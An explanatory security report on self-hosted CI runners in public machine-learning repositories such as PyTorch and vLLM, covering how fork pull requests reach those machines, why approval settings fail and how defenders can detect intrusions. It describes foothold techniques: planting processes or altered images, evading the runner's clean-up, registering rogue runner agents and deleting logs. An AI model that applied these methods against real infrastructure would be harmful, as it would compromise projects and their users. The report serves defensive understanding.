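# Self-hosted CI runners in public machine-learning repositories as footholds

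## How CI runners work and why machine-learning projects supply their own

Continuous integration (CI) automatically builds and tests each proposed change to a code base to catch mistakes before the change is merged into the main code. Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub and test it with GitHub's own CI service, GitHub Actions. A runner is the machine that runs the tests, together with the agent program that connects it to GitHub.

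GitHub supplies runners, but machine-learning projects often attach their own machines because their tests need GPUs (the graphics processors that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning) or less common chips. Testing a change means running it, so these machines execute code that strangers wrote. If a machine isn't rebuilt between jobs, anything a stranger's code left behind is still there during a later job that uses passwords. In August 2023, security researchers used such leftovers to reach release credentials of PyTorch, one of the most widely used machine-learning frameworks. A foothold is continuing control of one machine, from which an attacker can try to reach others.

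### From pull request to test log

Suppose someone outside the PyTorch project finds a faster way to multiply two matrices. The contributor copies the public repository into a personal account (the copy is called a fork), edits the code there and opens a fork pull request, which asks the project to accept the changes. GitHub's introduction to Actions defines opening a pull request as an event, which can trigger one or more workflows.

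A workflow is a text file, stored in the repository with the code, that lists jobs and the events that start them. A job is a series of steps, such as fetching the code, compiling it and running the tests, which one runner carries out in order. Jobs run in parallel unless the file makes one wait for another. PyTorch divides its workflows largely by how much computing they need. Its CI notes from about 2022 describe one workflow that runs on every pull request, a heavier one that checks commits on the main branch, and a subset of the heavier tests that runs every few hours. Other workflows package the finished software for distribution. By 2023 the repository had over 70 workflows and typically ran more than ten of them an hour.

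Each job has labels for the kind of machine it needs, and GitHub looks for an idle runner with the same labels. According to GitHub's *Requirements for self-hosted runner machines*, a runner has 60 seconds to pick up the job before GitHub puts it back in the queue, and a job that waits more than 24 hours fails. The runner then downloads the proposed code, runs the job's steps and sends back a log, which the project's maintainers can read alongside the pass or fail result on the pull request.

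The agent program opens the connection to GitHub, so the machine's owner does not have to let incoming traffic through the firewall. This makes it easy for a company to lend a server, but it also means that a contributor's code runs inside that firewall, with whatever network access the server has.

### Kinds of runner and kinds of credential

A GitHub-hosted runner is a virtual machine that GitHub creates for one job and then discards. A self-hosted runner is a machine that the project or a sponsor supplies and must secure. It may be a rented cloud machine, a server in a company's laboratory or a container on either.

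A persistent runner, which some projects call "non-ephemeral," takes one job after another without a rebuild. An ephemeral runner takes a single job, and its owner then destroys or rebuilds it. GitHub-hosted runners are always ephemeral, but self-hosted runners can be either.

Jobs often need credentials to authorize what they do, and four kinds matter here. One is the job token, which GitHub calls the GITHUB_TOKEN. GitHub issues one to each job and withdraws it when the job ends. Its permissions range from reading the repository to changing it. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, notes in its *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* that someone who steals a token with write permission could alter the repository's contents or releases.

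A repository secret is a password or key that a project stores with GitHub. A typical example is a key for uploading releases to cloud storage. GitHub passes the secret to the jobs that reference it. Anyone with write access to a repository can read all the secrets configured there, according to GitHub's security guidance.

A personal access token lets whoever holds it act as a user or bot account, and it lasts longer than any one job. It may give access to every repository the account can access. Projects often store one as a repository secret so that a bot can update or merge code.

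An instance role is a set of cloud permissions that belongs to a virtual machine, not to a job. Programs on the machine get temporary credentials for the role from the cloud provider's metadata service, which they reach at a local address. Any program that can reach that address can use the role, even if the job's workflow file doesn't name it.

### What GitHub rents out, and what the tests need

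According to the *Security Policy* included with PyTorch 2.6, a large part of the project's code runs only on specialised hardware such as GPUs. GitHub did not make GPU runners generally available until July 2024, when it announced machines with NVIDIA's T4, a card from 2018 (GitHub, 2024).

As of August 2026, GitHub's *Machine sizes for larger runners* still lists only one GPU configuration: one T4 with 16 GB of its own memory, four processor cores and 28 GB of main memory. According to GitHub's price list, it costs $0.052 a minute ($3.12 an hour) with Linux and $0.102 a minute with Windows. Customers need a paid Team or Enterprise Cloud plan to use it, and GitHub charges for it even in public repositories.

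Such a machine can check that a small model runs on an NVIDIA card, but it cannot test code that spreads a model over several GPUs, code for NVIDIA's newer cards, or code for ROCm, the software that AMD's GPUs use in place of NVIDIA's CUDA.

Pricing also favours self-hosting. When GitHub (2025) revised its charges, it confirmed that public repositories can use its standard runners, which have no GPU, and connect their own machines for free. It had planned to charge $0.002 a minute for self-hosted jobs in private repositories but postponed the fee after complaints; public repositories would have been exempt. GitHub charges public projects by the minute for a runner with an old GPU, but they can connect a sponsor's eight-GPU server without paying GitHub anything.

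How much this matters depends on volume, which can be very large. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) reports that vLLM, an open-source engine for running language models, used 13 million job minutes in June 2026, with a peak of 1,400 runners working at once. That is an average of about 300 runners busy day and night. At GitHub's T4 rate, the month would have cost about $676,000. The comparison is rough, since some jobs need no GPU and others need one much more powerful than a T4, but it shows why projects of this kind don't simply rent runners from GitHub for their tests.

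Long and heavy builds are another reason to self-host. GitHub stops jobs on its own runners after six hours, and Caliptra, an open-source chip project, cites that limit as one of its reasons. Memory can also run short. vLLM compiles CUDA code on machines with 512 GB, according to an April 2026 copy of its test fleet description, while the largest machine GitHub rents has 384 GB.

Projects now have less reason to self-host ARM machines (ARM is the processor family in most phones and a growing share of servers), because GitHub rents them with two to 64 cores. But hardware is not always the deciding factor. In April 2026 Keras, a library for building neural networks, moved all its CPU tests to self-hosted runners. The same change made the test file consistent with those for GPUs and Google's TPU chips, so convenience may have been part of the motive.

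### How PyTorch, vLLM and JAX supply their hardware

In about 2022, most of PyTorch's self-hosted runners were virtual machines on Amazon's cloud, AWS. The exception listed in the project's notes was the ROCm machines. By about 2023, some runners were probably on Google's cloud too, since a PyTorch commit from around then, *Change linux.gcp.a100 to linux.gcp.a100.large*, concerns runners with NVIDIA A100 cards and "gcp", short for Google Cloud Platform, in their label.

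Ownership of the fleet has since become more mixed. A working group moved the CI pipeline to the Linux Foundation in September 2024, according to PyTorch Foundation's *Working Groups*. The foundation's outgoing director wrote in February 2026 that its CI would be unsustainable without hardware and engineering time from members and partners; PyTorch Foundation (2026) names Meta, AWS, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA. More organisations may contribute machines in future, since PyTorch Foundation's *PyTorch Multi-Cloud CI Working Group* states the aim of letting any interested organisation do so. The existing scaling software hinders this because it can create machines only on AWS.

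PyTorch is also changing the machines that run its jobs. *Migrating a workflow from EC2 to OSDC*, a guide from the project's test-infrastructure repository in a copy from May 2026, describes how to move jobs off runners that execute them directly on an AWS virtual machine. The newer runners are on a cluster that uses Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines, and each job runs in a container. Both arrangements were in use at the time. PyTorch has begun to rely on outside repositories for some testing. A relay notifies approved repositories of new pull requests, and they run their own tests and send PyTorch the results.

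vLLM depends even more openly on loans. Its heavier tests run on Buildkite, a commercial CI service whose "agents" correspond to GitHub's runners, and draw on 58 queues of machines from several partner organisations. Luu puts the value of the donated fleet at millions of dollars a year. To join, a partner receives a queue name and a token and starts the agent; vLLM's staff need no access to the machine. The convenience has a price in uniformity, because some partners hand over full access to their hardware while others manage it themselves or impose strict security rules. The project's AWS machines include up to 208 with a single NVIDIA L4 card. Other queues cover AMD, Intel, ARM and TPU hardware.

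At least until recently, JAX, Google's framework for numerical computing, instead ran its GPU tests on an internal system that posted only the results to public pull requests. A reply to Rohanjames1997 in *CI for linux-aarch64*, a discussion from around the start of 2025, describes this setup. The project was then about to move more of that testing into the public repository.

### Why projects reuse runners

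A fresh machine for every job takes time to start, and the cloud provider may not have one available. In about 2021 Uriegas, in *[skip-ci] .github* switched PyTorch's Linux GPU machines from ephemeral to persistent because CI was running out of capacity. According to the note on the change, this would preserve capacity "at the expense of 'unclean' nodes". Around 2022 Uriegas, in *ci*, did the same for a large group of Linux runners, because creating machines sent many requests to AWS and GitHub. Both limit how many requests they accept, so queues could result.

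Reusing a runner also preserves its caches, so a machine that has just tested one change to PyTorch or vLLM already has most of what the next test needs on its disk. For vLLM, the slowest and most expensive parts of CI are building the standard container image, which includes compiling CUDA code, and downloading model weights.

With extra engineering, a project can get much of this benefit without reusing machines. The machines vLLM rents by the hour each run one job and then shut down, but they start from a stored disk image or use shared caches. Every builder can read the cache of compiled code, but only builders for the main branch can write to it. All jobs in a cluster share the storage that holds model weights.

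A shortage of hardware is harder to solve. PyTorch's migration guide mentions a single B200, one of NVIDIA's newer data-centre GPUs, on the project's own cluster. In 2023, PyTorch had so few A100 runners that nightly performance tests occupied all of them and left none for shorter tests. Such machines can't run tests while they are being wiped and rebuilt. vLLM divides a large GPU into slices so that seven jobs can share one H200 at the same time. It discards its AWS machines after every job, but its eight-GPU A100 server and its ARM server each run an agent in an endless loop.

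Administrators also leave runners persistent out of inertia. With the default settings, a self-hosted runner finishes a job and waits for the next. GitHub introduced an ephemeral mode in September 2021, but the administrator has to choose it when registering the runner (GitHub, 2021). In this mode, GitHub removes the runner from its list after one job but leaves the owner to wipe the machine. If the owner registers the same disk again without cleaning it, whatever the earlier job left there can remain for the next one.

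FlashInfer, a library of GPU routines for language models, moved its release workflows from always-on AWS machines to ephemeral runners in February 2026 (yongwww, 2026, *ci*).

### GitHub's advice on public repositories

As of June 2026, GitHub advises that self-hosted runners "should almost never be used for public repositories". It warns that any user can compromise the machine by opening a pull request against a public repository, and that the next job may not get a clean machine. It also urges caution with private repositories, where anyone with read access can usually do the same. If an organisation shares one runner among several repositories, a compromise can spread to all of them. Owners should therefore keep as little sensitive material on the machine as possible and check whether it can reach services such as the cloud metadata service.

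GitHub's guidance on ephemeral runners is less clear. On its security page, GitHub warns that destroying a self-hosted runner after each job may not work as intended, because there is no way to guarantee that the runner handles only one job. On its requirements page, however, GitHub guarantees that it assigns only one job to an ephemeral runner. The warning probably applies to home-made clean-up systems that do not use the ephemeral mode, though the security page does not state this explicitly.

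OWASP also generally advises against self-hosted runners in public repositories, but it lists precautions for projects that use them anyway, such as manually approving outsiders' jobs. The Apache Software Foundation, which houses hundreds of open-source projects, permits them but does not recommend them. Its guidance, *Self-hosted runners*, cites "significant security issues."

If a project's code needs an AMD accelerator or eight linked GPUs, following the advice to "almost never" use self-hosted runners would mean leaving that code untested in public. PyTorch keeps some persistent runners for availability and accepts that jobs from unrelated pull requests may run one after another on the same machine. To limit what an intruder could find there, its policy is not to rely on repository secrets and to build releases only on ephemeral machines.

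## How a contributor's code reaches a self-hosted machine

Before a proposed change runs on a project's own machine, GitHub determines who may start the workflow, which version of the workflow file to use, which runner matches the job's labels, whether that runner's group accepts the repository, and whether a maintainer must approve the run. If a public repository has self-hosted runners and otherwise default settings, a contributor whose earlier change the project accepted can pass all these checks and run new code on the machine before anyone else has read it.

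### The workflow file arrives with the pull request

Anyone with a GitHub account can open a pull request from a fork, which produces a pull_request event. But only people with write access can push a commit to the repository's own branches (the push event) or start a workflow by hand.

For `pull_request` events, GitHub reads the workflow file from a temporary merge of the contributor's branch and the project's branch. This lets a contributor who repairs the test configuration see whether the repair works before anyone merges it, but it also gives the contributor control of the file. In *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All*, the security researcher adnanthekhan explains that a fork can change any part of the file, including the line that names the machine the job runs on. GitHub intends this behavior but doesn't advertise it widely.

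Suppose a project checks spelling on a GitHub-hosted runner and runs its GPU tests on a sponsor's server, and only maintainers start the GPU tests. An outsider can propose a change to the spelling workflow that makes it run on the sponsor's server. GitHub uses the workflow file with the outsider's change merged in for this run, even if the maintainers wrote the file on the main branch carefully.

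### Labels and runner groups

By default, any workflow running for a repository can use a runner that belongs to that repository by naming one of the runner's labels, so labels do not restrict access.

Vincent (2024), in *GitHub Actions exploitation*, tested this on two open-source projects with persistent self-hosted runners. Scroll, a blockchain company, used its runner for benchmarks that developers started by hand, and the Haskell language server, a programming tool, used its runner to build releases. In each case, Vincent proposed a new workflow that started on pull_request and named the runner's label, and the runner executed it. The projects had reserved the runners for these jobs only by convention.

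An organisation can use runner groups to limit which repositories may use which machines. Every organisation has a default group, and a new runner joins it unless the administrator specifies another. According to GitHub's *Managing access to self-hosted runners using groups*, only private repositories can use a group's runners by default, but the owner can override this.

This default protects a company that never meant to offer its machines to the public, but it does not help a project like PyTorch, which wants to test public pull requests on its own GPUs and so must give a public repository access to them. Administrators can also attach a runner directly to one repository, bypassing the organisation's runner groups. An organisation can forbid these repository-level runners, though its workflows can still use organisation-level ones.

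### How one typo fix removes the approval check

In April 2021 GitHub began to require approval from someone with write access before running workflows for first-time contributors. Three months later it let maintainers adjust the rule, which now has three settings. The loosest requires approval only for people who are new to GitHub and have never contributed to the repository. The default requires it for everyone who has never contributed to the repository, and the strictest requires it for everyone who is not a member of the repository or its organisation.

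Under the two looser settings, a person counts as a contributor once the project has merged a single commit or pull request of theirs. GitHub warns that a malicious user could qualify with a typo fix. A commit merged as part of someone else's pull request also counts.

In July 2023, the researcher adnanthekhan used this route against GitHub's runner-images, the public repository for the system images on GitHub's own hosted runners. The repository had persistent self-hosted runners and the default approval setting. After a maintainer merged the researcher's one-character correction, GitHub ran workflows from the researcher's next pull request on the self-hosted machines without requiring approval. GitHub paid a $20,000 bounty for the report.

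According to adnanthekhan, the staff who approved and merged the correction did nothing wrong. They correctly judged that it was good. The approval setting then treated their decision as permission for the same account to run any code, with no expiry date.

The weakness of the approval rule makes more sense given its purpose, which GitHub describes as limiting who can use up computing time on GitHub-hosted runners. If a stranger misuses one, the project loses only some machine time. GitHub tells owners of self-hosted runners to consider the risk to their own infrastructure whatever approval setting they choose.

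### Why pull_request is enough

Much of the security advice about GitHub Actions concerns a different event, pull_request_target. A workflow triggered by pull_request from a fork gets a read-only job token and no repository secrets, so it can't label or comment on the pull request. GitHub added pull_request_target in 2020 to allow such tasks (Houwing, 2026, *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*). This event runs the project's own workflow file with the project's credentials.

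Apache's *Important Security Information for GitHub Actions*, a guide for contributors, compares these two events with push and with workflow_run, which starts one workflow after another:

| Event | Source of the workflow file | Repository secrets | Job token |
|---|---|---|---|
| pull_request, from a fork | Merge of the fork and the project's branch | No | Read-only |
| pull_request_target | Project's default branch | Yes | Usually read and write |
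| push | Branch that received the commit | Yes | Usually read and write |
| workflow_run | Project's default branch | Yes | Usually read and write |

With pull_request_target, an outsider can't change which machine the job uses, but the project's workflow may download the outsider's code and run it with access to the project's secrets, a mistake known as a "pwn request". Approval settings don't prevent this, because GitHub always runs these workflows without requiring approval.

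The pull_request event is enough to expose a self-hosted runner. Apache rates that event as low-risk and generally safe for untrusted code, which is fair for jobs on GitHub-hosted machines, where a stranger's program gets only a token that can read an already public repository. On a persistent self-hosted runner, the program may still be on the machine when a later job receives secrets, so withholding secrets from the stranger's own job doesn't keep them safe.

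A project can therefore follow all the advice about pull_request_target and still be exposed. In June, GitHub (2026) made pwn requests harder with version 7 of checkout, the standard step for downloading code. In its common uses, the new version refuses to fetch a fork's code in a pull_request_target workflow, but GitHub did not change pull_request.

A workflow that starts on pull_request_target and runs a fork's code on a persistent machine is worse than one that makes only one of these mistakes. The outsider gets the project's credentials at once and can wait on the machine for more, and no approval setting applies.

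### Three stricter controls

The simplest improvement is to choose the strictest approval setting, so that contributors still need approval after having a typo fix accepted. GitHub asks for approval if either the author of the pull request or the person who triggered the event needs it.

A maintainer then has to decide whether the code is safe to run. GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* advises particular care with changes to workflow files. Changes to build scripts and tests are also a risk, since the runner executes those too. In a large change to GPU code, a few harmful lines could be hard to spot. Once the maintainer approves, the job runs on the same machine with the same access as any other job. GitHub deletes runs that wait more than 30 days for approval.

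Runner groups can prevent an outsider from choosing the machine. An owner can limit a group to selected repositories and to named workflow files on a particular branch, such as the release workflow on main. According to GitHub, only jobs defined directly in those files can then use the group. A fork's version of the file comes from the temporary merge, not main, so it should not qualify. If the branch is also protected so that only certain people or bots can merge into it, a contributor with ordinary write access can't change the approved file either.

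This suits a machine that builds releases, like the one Vincent reached in the Haskell project. It does less for a machine that tests pull requests, because one of the approved workflows has to download and run the contributor's code, even though the project still controls the steps and the choice of machine.

Smaller projects may also be unable to use this workflow restriction. GitHub includes it in its instructions for enterprises but not in those for ordinary organisations, which suggests that it requires an enterprise plan. In 2023, adnanthekhan described such restrictions as new and hard to configure.

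NVIDIA has built a third control for its open-source projects, a GitHub application called *copy-pr-bot* that copies vetted code into the company's own repository. NVIDIA's *CI/CD* guide for Megatron Bridge, one of its model libraries, describes the procedure. The library's main tests start on push, not on pull_request. When someone opens a pull request, the bot waits until either a verified NVIDIA contributor has signed all the commits or an NVIDIA employee has posted a comment approving one commit by its identifier. The bot then copies the code to a new branch in NVIDIA's repository, and this push starts the tests.

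If the contributor adds another commit, the tests don't start again until that commit also has a valid signature or an approval. This prevents a contributor from showing the reviewer harmless code and then replacing it. A November 2026 copy of NVIDIA's *CI/CD* guide for NeMo RL, a reinforcement-learning library, has the same rule. An NVIDIA developer must approve a specific commit from an outside contributor before the GPU tests start.

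Copying makes a mistaken approval more serious because GitHub treats the copied branch as the project's own. Its jobs can receive secrets and usually a token with write permission, which a fork's pull_request job would not get. The copy also includes the contributor's version of the workflow file. A project that uses this method should therefore restrict the job token and keep secrets away from the test branches.

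The bot also does not by itself stop an outsider from proposing a separate workflow that starts on pull_request and targets the GPU machine, as Vincent did at Scroll. A restricted runner group could block that job, and so could the event rules that GitHub introduced in 2026, which let an administrator list the events that may start workflows. The runner group is more precise because an event rule applies to a whole repository. NeMo RL also uses pull-request events for light checks, such as looking for accidentally committed passwords, and banning the event would probably stop those too.

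### When there are too many approvals

An objection to manual approval is that maintainers will stop reading the code carefully. A busy project may receive pull requests all day from contributors who are waiting for test results. One common failure listed in NVIDIA's guide for Megatron Bridge is that tests never start because nobody has signed or approved the commits. Maintainers who want to avoid such delays have a reason to approve code before reading it.

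PyTorch's security policy requires approval for pull requests from non-members. The project readily gives regular contributors write access to keep the number of approvals fairly low, so that maintainers can concentrate on people they don't know.

To limit what the extra people can do, PyTorch allows only administrators and a merge bot to merge code into its main and release branches. The bot checks that the reviewers required for the changed files have approved the change. Jobs that use the bot's credentials must run on ephemeral machines.

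These measures protect PyTorch's code better than its test machines. Someone with write access can't merge a change alone but can, by default, run code on the runners without approval. They can also edit a workflow file on an unprotected branch to give the workflow's job token more permissions. Each additional account with write access therefore gives attackers another password or token they might steal.

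PyTorch gives no figures in the policy for how many approvals this saves, so it is hard to tell whether the tradeoff is worthwhile. However, GitHub (2026) reported in July that recent attacks had used compromised credentials to push malicious workflows, which then stole more credentials. PyTorch's reply answers the objection about overloaded reviewers, but relies more on the security of its contributors' accounts.

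PyTorch may not need to give regular contributors write access to spare them the wait for approval. GitHub's strictest approval setting exempts members of the organisation, so PyTorch could perhaps make these contributors members without write access. They could still run unreviewed code on the test machines, but someone who stole one of their accounts could not push branches to the repository.

Since 2026, projects have also been able to give someone write access without letting that person run workflows. GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* describes "actor rules", which let an administrator list the people, roles and bots that may start workflows. These rules would reduce the risk from stolen accounts, but they wouldn't solve PyTorch's original problem, because the project gives people write access partly so that their tests can start without delay.

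### Which defaults apply in late 2026

Despite these risks, GitHub's default setting as of August 2026 still requires no approval for anyone who has contributed before, and its documentation does not distinguish between new and old repositories. An owner has to select the stricter setting. Since July 2025, organisations have been able to use GitHub's API to set and audit both this choice and the list of repositories that may create their own runners, which makes it easier to check hundreds of repositories at once.

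According to Houwing, GitHub made job tokens read-only by default for new organisations and repositories in February 2023, but existing ones had to opt in. GitHub explains that a new repository in an organisation inherits the organisation's setting. A repository created today can therefore still start with a write token if its organisation predates the change. Pull requests from forks to public repositories get a read-only token regardless of the default. The older default still matters because an intruder on a shared machine might capture the tokens of later jobs.

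GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) describes other changes, which took effect for everyone on 8 December 2025. GitHub now always takes pull_request_target workflows from the default branch. Previously, a pull request could target an old branch and start an outdated workflow there, even if the maintainers had already fixed the flaw on the main branch. For pull_request, GitHub now checks the access rules of deployment environments (named sets of credentials) against the temporary merge instead of the contributor's branch, whose name the contributor can choose.

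Projects get the safer checkout step by adopting version 7. GitHub planned to extend the restriction to older supported versions on 16 July 2026 but postponed the change. Projects that specify an exact older version have to upgrade it themselves, and any project can turn the protection off for a particular step.

In July 2026 GitHub also began to hold any workflow run in a public repository that it identifies as a potentially malicious run. Someone with write access has to approve the run in a logged-in browser session, so a stolen access token alone is not enough. Owners don't need to enable this protection. It might catch some attacks through fork pull requests, but GitHub designed it to stop attacks that use stolen credentials, and did not explain in its announcement how it recognises a suspicious run.

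GitHub (2026) released the actor and event rules as a preview in June and had made them generally available by September. Administrators have to write the rules themselves, although they can first try them in a mode that records what a rule would block without blocking it. Smith (2026), in *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI*, reported that GitHub would also begin blocking pull_request_target by default on 2 November.

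Houwing notes that many of the year's protections are optional for existing organisations. LeMagIT's *CI/CD : GitHub décline son arsenal pour limiter les attaques* (2026) concludes that GitHub's strategy will work only if projects use the new tools. Self-hosted runners are even less protected, because the automatic changes mostly concern pull_request_target and stolen credentials. If a project attached a GPU server to a public repository in 2022 and hasn't changed its settings since, a contributor with one merged typo fix can probably still run code on that server without approval.

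## What remains on a persistent runner between jobs

Code from a pull request can keep affecting a persistent runner for days after its test job finishes. GitHub's agent program cleans up after each job so that the next one works properly, but it does not return the machine to a known clean state. The owner has to rebuild the machine to do that.

### What a job can leave behind

The simplest thing a job can leave behind is a background process that keeps running after the job finishes normally and can watch the next one. GitHub warns that one job can read a later job's environment variables, which often hold passwords. Some jobs also put secrets on a command line, where other programs on the machine can see them.

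Altered files survive a restart of the machine, unlike background processes. An intruder's job could replace the compiler that later jobs use, or change the search path (the list of folders where the system looks for programs) so that later jobs find a different compiler first. A later job would then run the intruder's code with its own credentials, even if the intruder had left nothing running.

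How much a job can alter depends on the account that runs the agent. By default this is not root, the account with full control of a Linux machine, but owners often make root access easy to gain. On one of Scroll's runners, Vincent found that the agent's account could become root without a password. *From Self-Hosted GitHub Runner to Self-Hosted Backdoor*, a 2022 report by the security company Praetorian, describes an authorised attack on a client where the agent's account had permission to use Docker, which runs programs in containers with their own file systems. That permission was enough to gain root on the machine outside the container.

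A container running in the background can outlast the job that started it. Docker also keeps images, the templates for containers, on disk. If an intruder saves an altered image under the name of the project's usual test image, a later job that uses the local copy will run inside the altered version.

Leftover source code matters because jobs for the same repository usually share a working folder. If a later job doesn't reset the folder, it may run a build script that an earlier job changed.

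Build caches are harder to check because people rarely inspect compiled code. If a test build and a release build use the same cache, an intruder could pass altered code from one to the other without stealing any credential. A cache on a persistent runner's own disk lacks the write restrictions of vLLM's shared cache unless the owner adds them.

### What the agent's clean-up removes

When a job ends, the agent looks for and stops processes that the job left running. It identifies them by a marker that it gave the job, which each process normally inherits from the one that started it. Praetorian showed that a job's own code can change the marker so that the agent does not stop the process. Praetorian's background container also kept running after its job ended. The clean-up is adequate for a server that a test accidentally leaves running, but it can't be relied on to stop a program written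 to survive it.

The runner agent also empties its temporary folder automatically, and a built-in clean-up handles the working folder, according to GitHub's guide to agentic workflows, in which an AI model does part of the job. In some jobs, though, this clean-up misses files. Bos's *Cleaning up files changed by a GitHub Action* describes leftover files as a common problem on self-hosted runners, usually caused by a container that runs as root and creates files that the runner agent, running under an ordinary account, has no permission to change.

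The standard checkout step also resets the repository's folder at the start of the next job, which can remove an implant that happens to be there. On GitHub's machines, adnanthekhan put one implant in the repository folder by mistake, and the next scheduled build deleted it. They had meant to use the home folder, which the reset doesn't touch.

None of these steps restores altered system programs or deletes container images and build caches, which owners usually want to keep.

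### Credentials that arrive with jobs and credentials on the disk

A credential may be on the runner only briefly but remain valid long afterwards, so an owner needs to know both durations.

| Credential | Where it is on the runner | How long it works |
|---|---|---|
| Job token | The job's environment or the checkout step's saved settings, while the job runs | Until the job ends |
| Repository secret | The job's environment, memory or generated scripts, while the job runs | Until it expires or someone replaces it |
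| Runner's registration key | A file on the disk, at all times | Probably until the owner removes the registration |
| SSH key or access token that an administrator left there | A home folder or elsewhere on the disk, at all times | Until it expires or someone replaces it |

An intruder can take a job token or a repository secret only while a job that has it is running. GitHub clears secrets from memory if the workflow doesn't refer to them, but acknowledges that a determined attacker can collect the job token and any secrets the workflow uses. If a workflow inserts a secret directly into a command, the agent writes a script containing that secret to disk.

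The checkout step saves the job token so later steps can fetch or upload code. Before version 6, it wrote the token into the repository's settings file. Since then it has used a separate file in the temporary folder, which makes accidental disclosure less likely. A hostile program running under the same account can probably read either file.

A persistent runner also keeps its registration key between jobs. According to *Runner Authentication and Authorization*, a design document for GitHub's runner software, the software creates a public and a private key when an administrator registers the machine. It sends the public key to GitHub and stores the private key in a file, which it later uses to get permission to collect jobs. On Windows, encryption ties the file to that machine, but on Linux and macOS only file permissions protect it. Someone who copied the key from a Linux runner might therefore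 be able to collect that runner's jobs on another computer, and changing the project's passwords would not prevent this.

Administrators leave other credentials on these machines by accident or for convenience. Through a test job on the Haskell project's runner, Vincent could see the machine's entire disk. The file listing included root's folder for SSH keys (used to log in to other servers), root's command history and a file called token.txt. Scroll's benchmark workflow used SSH to log in to a second server, so an attacker who controlled the runner could have reached that server too.

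### Why a short token lifetime does not help much

GitHub revokes a job token when the job ends and refreshes it for no more than 24 hours, even though a job on a self-hosted runner may last up to five days. These limits protect a project well if someone finds an old token in a log or backup, because the token no longer works.

Job tokens that expire give little protection against an intruder's program already on the runner. Each new job brings a fresh token, which the program can use immediately. If a release build takes three hours, the intruder has up to three hours to change a branch or replace a release file, and those changes remain after the token expires.

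Short-lived credentials are more useful as a replacement for repository secrets. GitHub recommends that jobs get temporary cloud credentials instead of using a stored cloud password. An intruder who copies a stored password can leave the runner and use it for months. With temporary credentials, the intruder has to keep the foothold to steal new ones as the old ones expire, so removing the foothold ends the access.

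Manual review has a similar limitation. A project can require a reviewer to approve a job before GitHub releases certain secrets to it, but GitHub warns that such a job is still exposed on a self-hosted runner. If an intruder already controls the runner, a reviewer can correctly approve a harmless release job and GitHub will still send its secrets to the compromised machine.

### How long an intruder might wait

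A simple model gives a rough estimate of the delay before a privileged job reaches a given machine. Assume that a project runs 10 jobs an hour, spread evenly over 50 persistent runners, and that 5% of the jobs are privileged, meaning they carry a write token or a secret worth stealing. These figures are illustrative, not measured from any project. Each machine then gets 10/50 = 0.2 jobs an hour, of which r = 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 are privileged, or one every 100 hours on average.

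To find the chance of meeting at least one in t hours, divide the time into n short slices. The chance that a privileged job arrives in any one slice is about rt/n, so the chance that none arrives in any of them is (1 − rt/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−rt). The chance of at least one is therefore:

P = 1 − exp(−rt)

With r = 0.01, P is about 21% after 24 hours and 70% after 120 hours. Rates add across machines, so if an intruder were on five of the 50 runners, P would reach 70% in 24 hours.

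The formula assumes that privileged jobs are equally likely to arrive at any hour, independently of one another, and that each machine is equally likely to get the job. The second assumption is plausible if all 50 machines have the same labels and similar workloads.

The assumption of random timing is less realistic. Many projects build releases on a fixed schedule, which anyone can read in the public workflow file. adnanthekhan opened the pull request shortly before a nightly build, so needed little luck. The formula's figure is too low for an intruder who knows the schedule. It can also be too high if a project runs all its privileged jobs on one release day each month, because an intruder who arrives at a random time will probably wait longer than the average rate suggests.

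Owners may also underestimate r by overlooking ordinary tests that run after a merge, which count as privileged if their job tokens can write to the repository.

If the project never schedules a privileged job on these machines, r is 0 and P = 1 − exp(0) = 0, however long the intruder waits. PyTorch's policy of building releases only on ephemeral machines moves r toward 0. A restricted runner group would help keep it there, since one mislabelled job could otherwise bring a secret to the machine. But P covers only credentials that arrive with later jobs, so the intruder could still use keys on the disk or the machine's instance role, or alter a cache that other builds share.

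### Malware that turns machines into runners

An intruder can also keep control of a machine by installing a second copy of GitHub's agent and connecting it to a different repository, through which the intruder can send the machine jobs. adnanthekhan did this in 2023 and stayed on one of GitHub's runners for five days. In late 2025, criminals used the method on a large scale.

On 24 November 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud 2.0 (a program that copies itself from victim to victim) spread through npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counted 796 infected packages, with more than 20 million combined weekly downloads. When someone installed an infected package, the malicious code collected passwords and published them in public GitHub repositories, which exposed data from at least 500 GitHub users.

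The worm also registered infected machines as self-hosted runners. Pellitteri and Lo Prete (2026), in *How threat actors are using self-hosted GitHub Actions runners as backdoors*, reconstruct the procedure from the worm's code. If the worm found a GitHub token with sufficient permissions, it created a new public repository and obtained a registration code for it. It then installed the official agent in a hidden folder, under the runner name SHA1HULUD. A workflow in the new repository ran text from the discussion page on the infected machine. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, also reports that the worm registered machines in this way.

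This foothold was fairly fragile, because the agent stopped when the machine restarted. But the agent comes with a tool that installs it as a system service, which starts automatically, and Pellitteri and Lo Prete warn that an attacker could use this tool. These accounts contain no evidence that the attackers got much from the runners. A day after the outbreak, Datadog Security Labs believed that nobody had yet sent commands through them.

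The worm shows that an intruder can gain control of a test machine without a fork pull request. If a runner installed an infected package during an ordinary job, the worm could have run there too. Destroying an ephemeral runner would have removed the extra agent, but the worm could already have copied that job's credentials.

### How to detect a foothold

GitHub's list of workflow runs shows when each job ran and what it printed, but it is weak evidence for detecting an intrusion because an attacker with a stolen token that has enough permissions can delete these records. adnanthekhan used the nightly build's token to delete the logs of the pull request that had installed the implants. Praetorian's team also deleted its runs.

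Attackers now routinely delete the workflow runs they use to steal secrets. According to StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom*, an attacker has been using stolen GitHub tokens since 10 November 2026 to add secret-stealing code to repositories, then reversing the change and deleting the workflow run, usually within a minute. The deletion leaves a gap in the run numbers, which is a good reason to investigate but doesn't show what the job did. Even a run list with no visible gaps can't rule out an intruder who is still waiting for a token.

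The agent keeps a more detailed log of each job, but according to GitHub's *Monitoring and troubleshooting self-hosted runners*, it stores these files on the runner itself, where an intruder who controls the machine could edit them. The logs are better evidence if the runner sends them to a separate system as it works, using an account that can add entries but not delete them.

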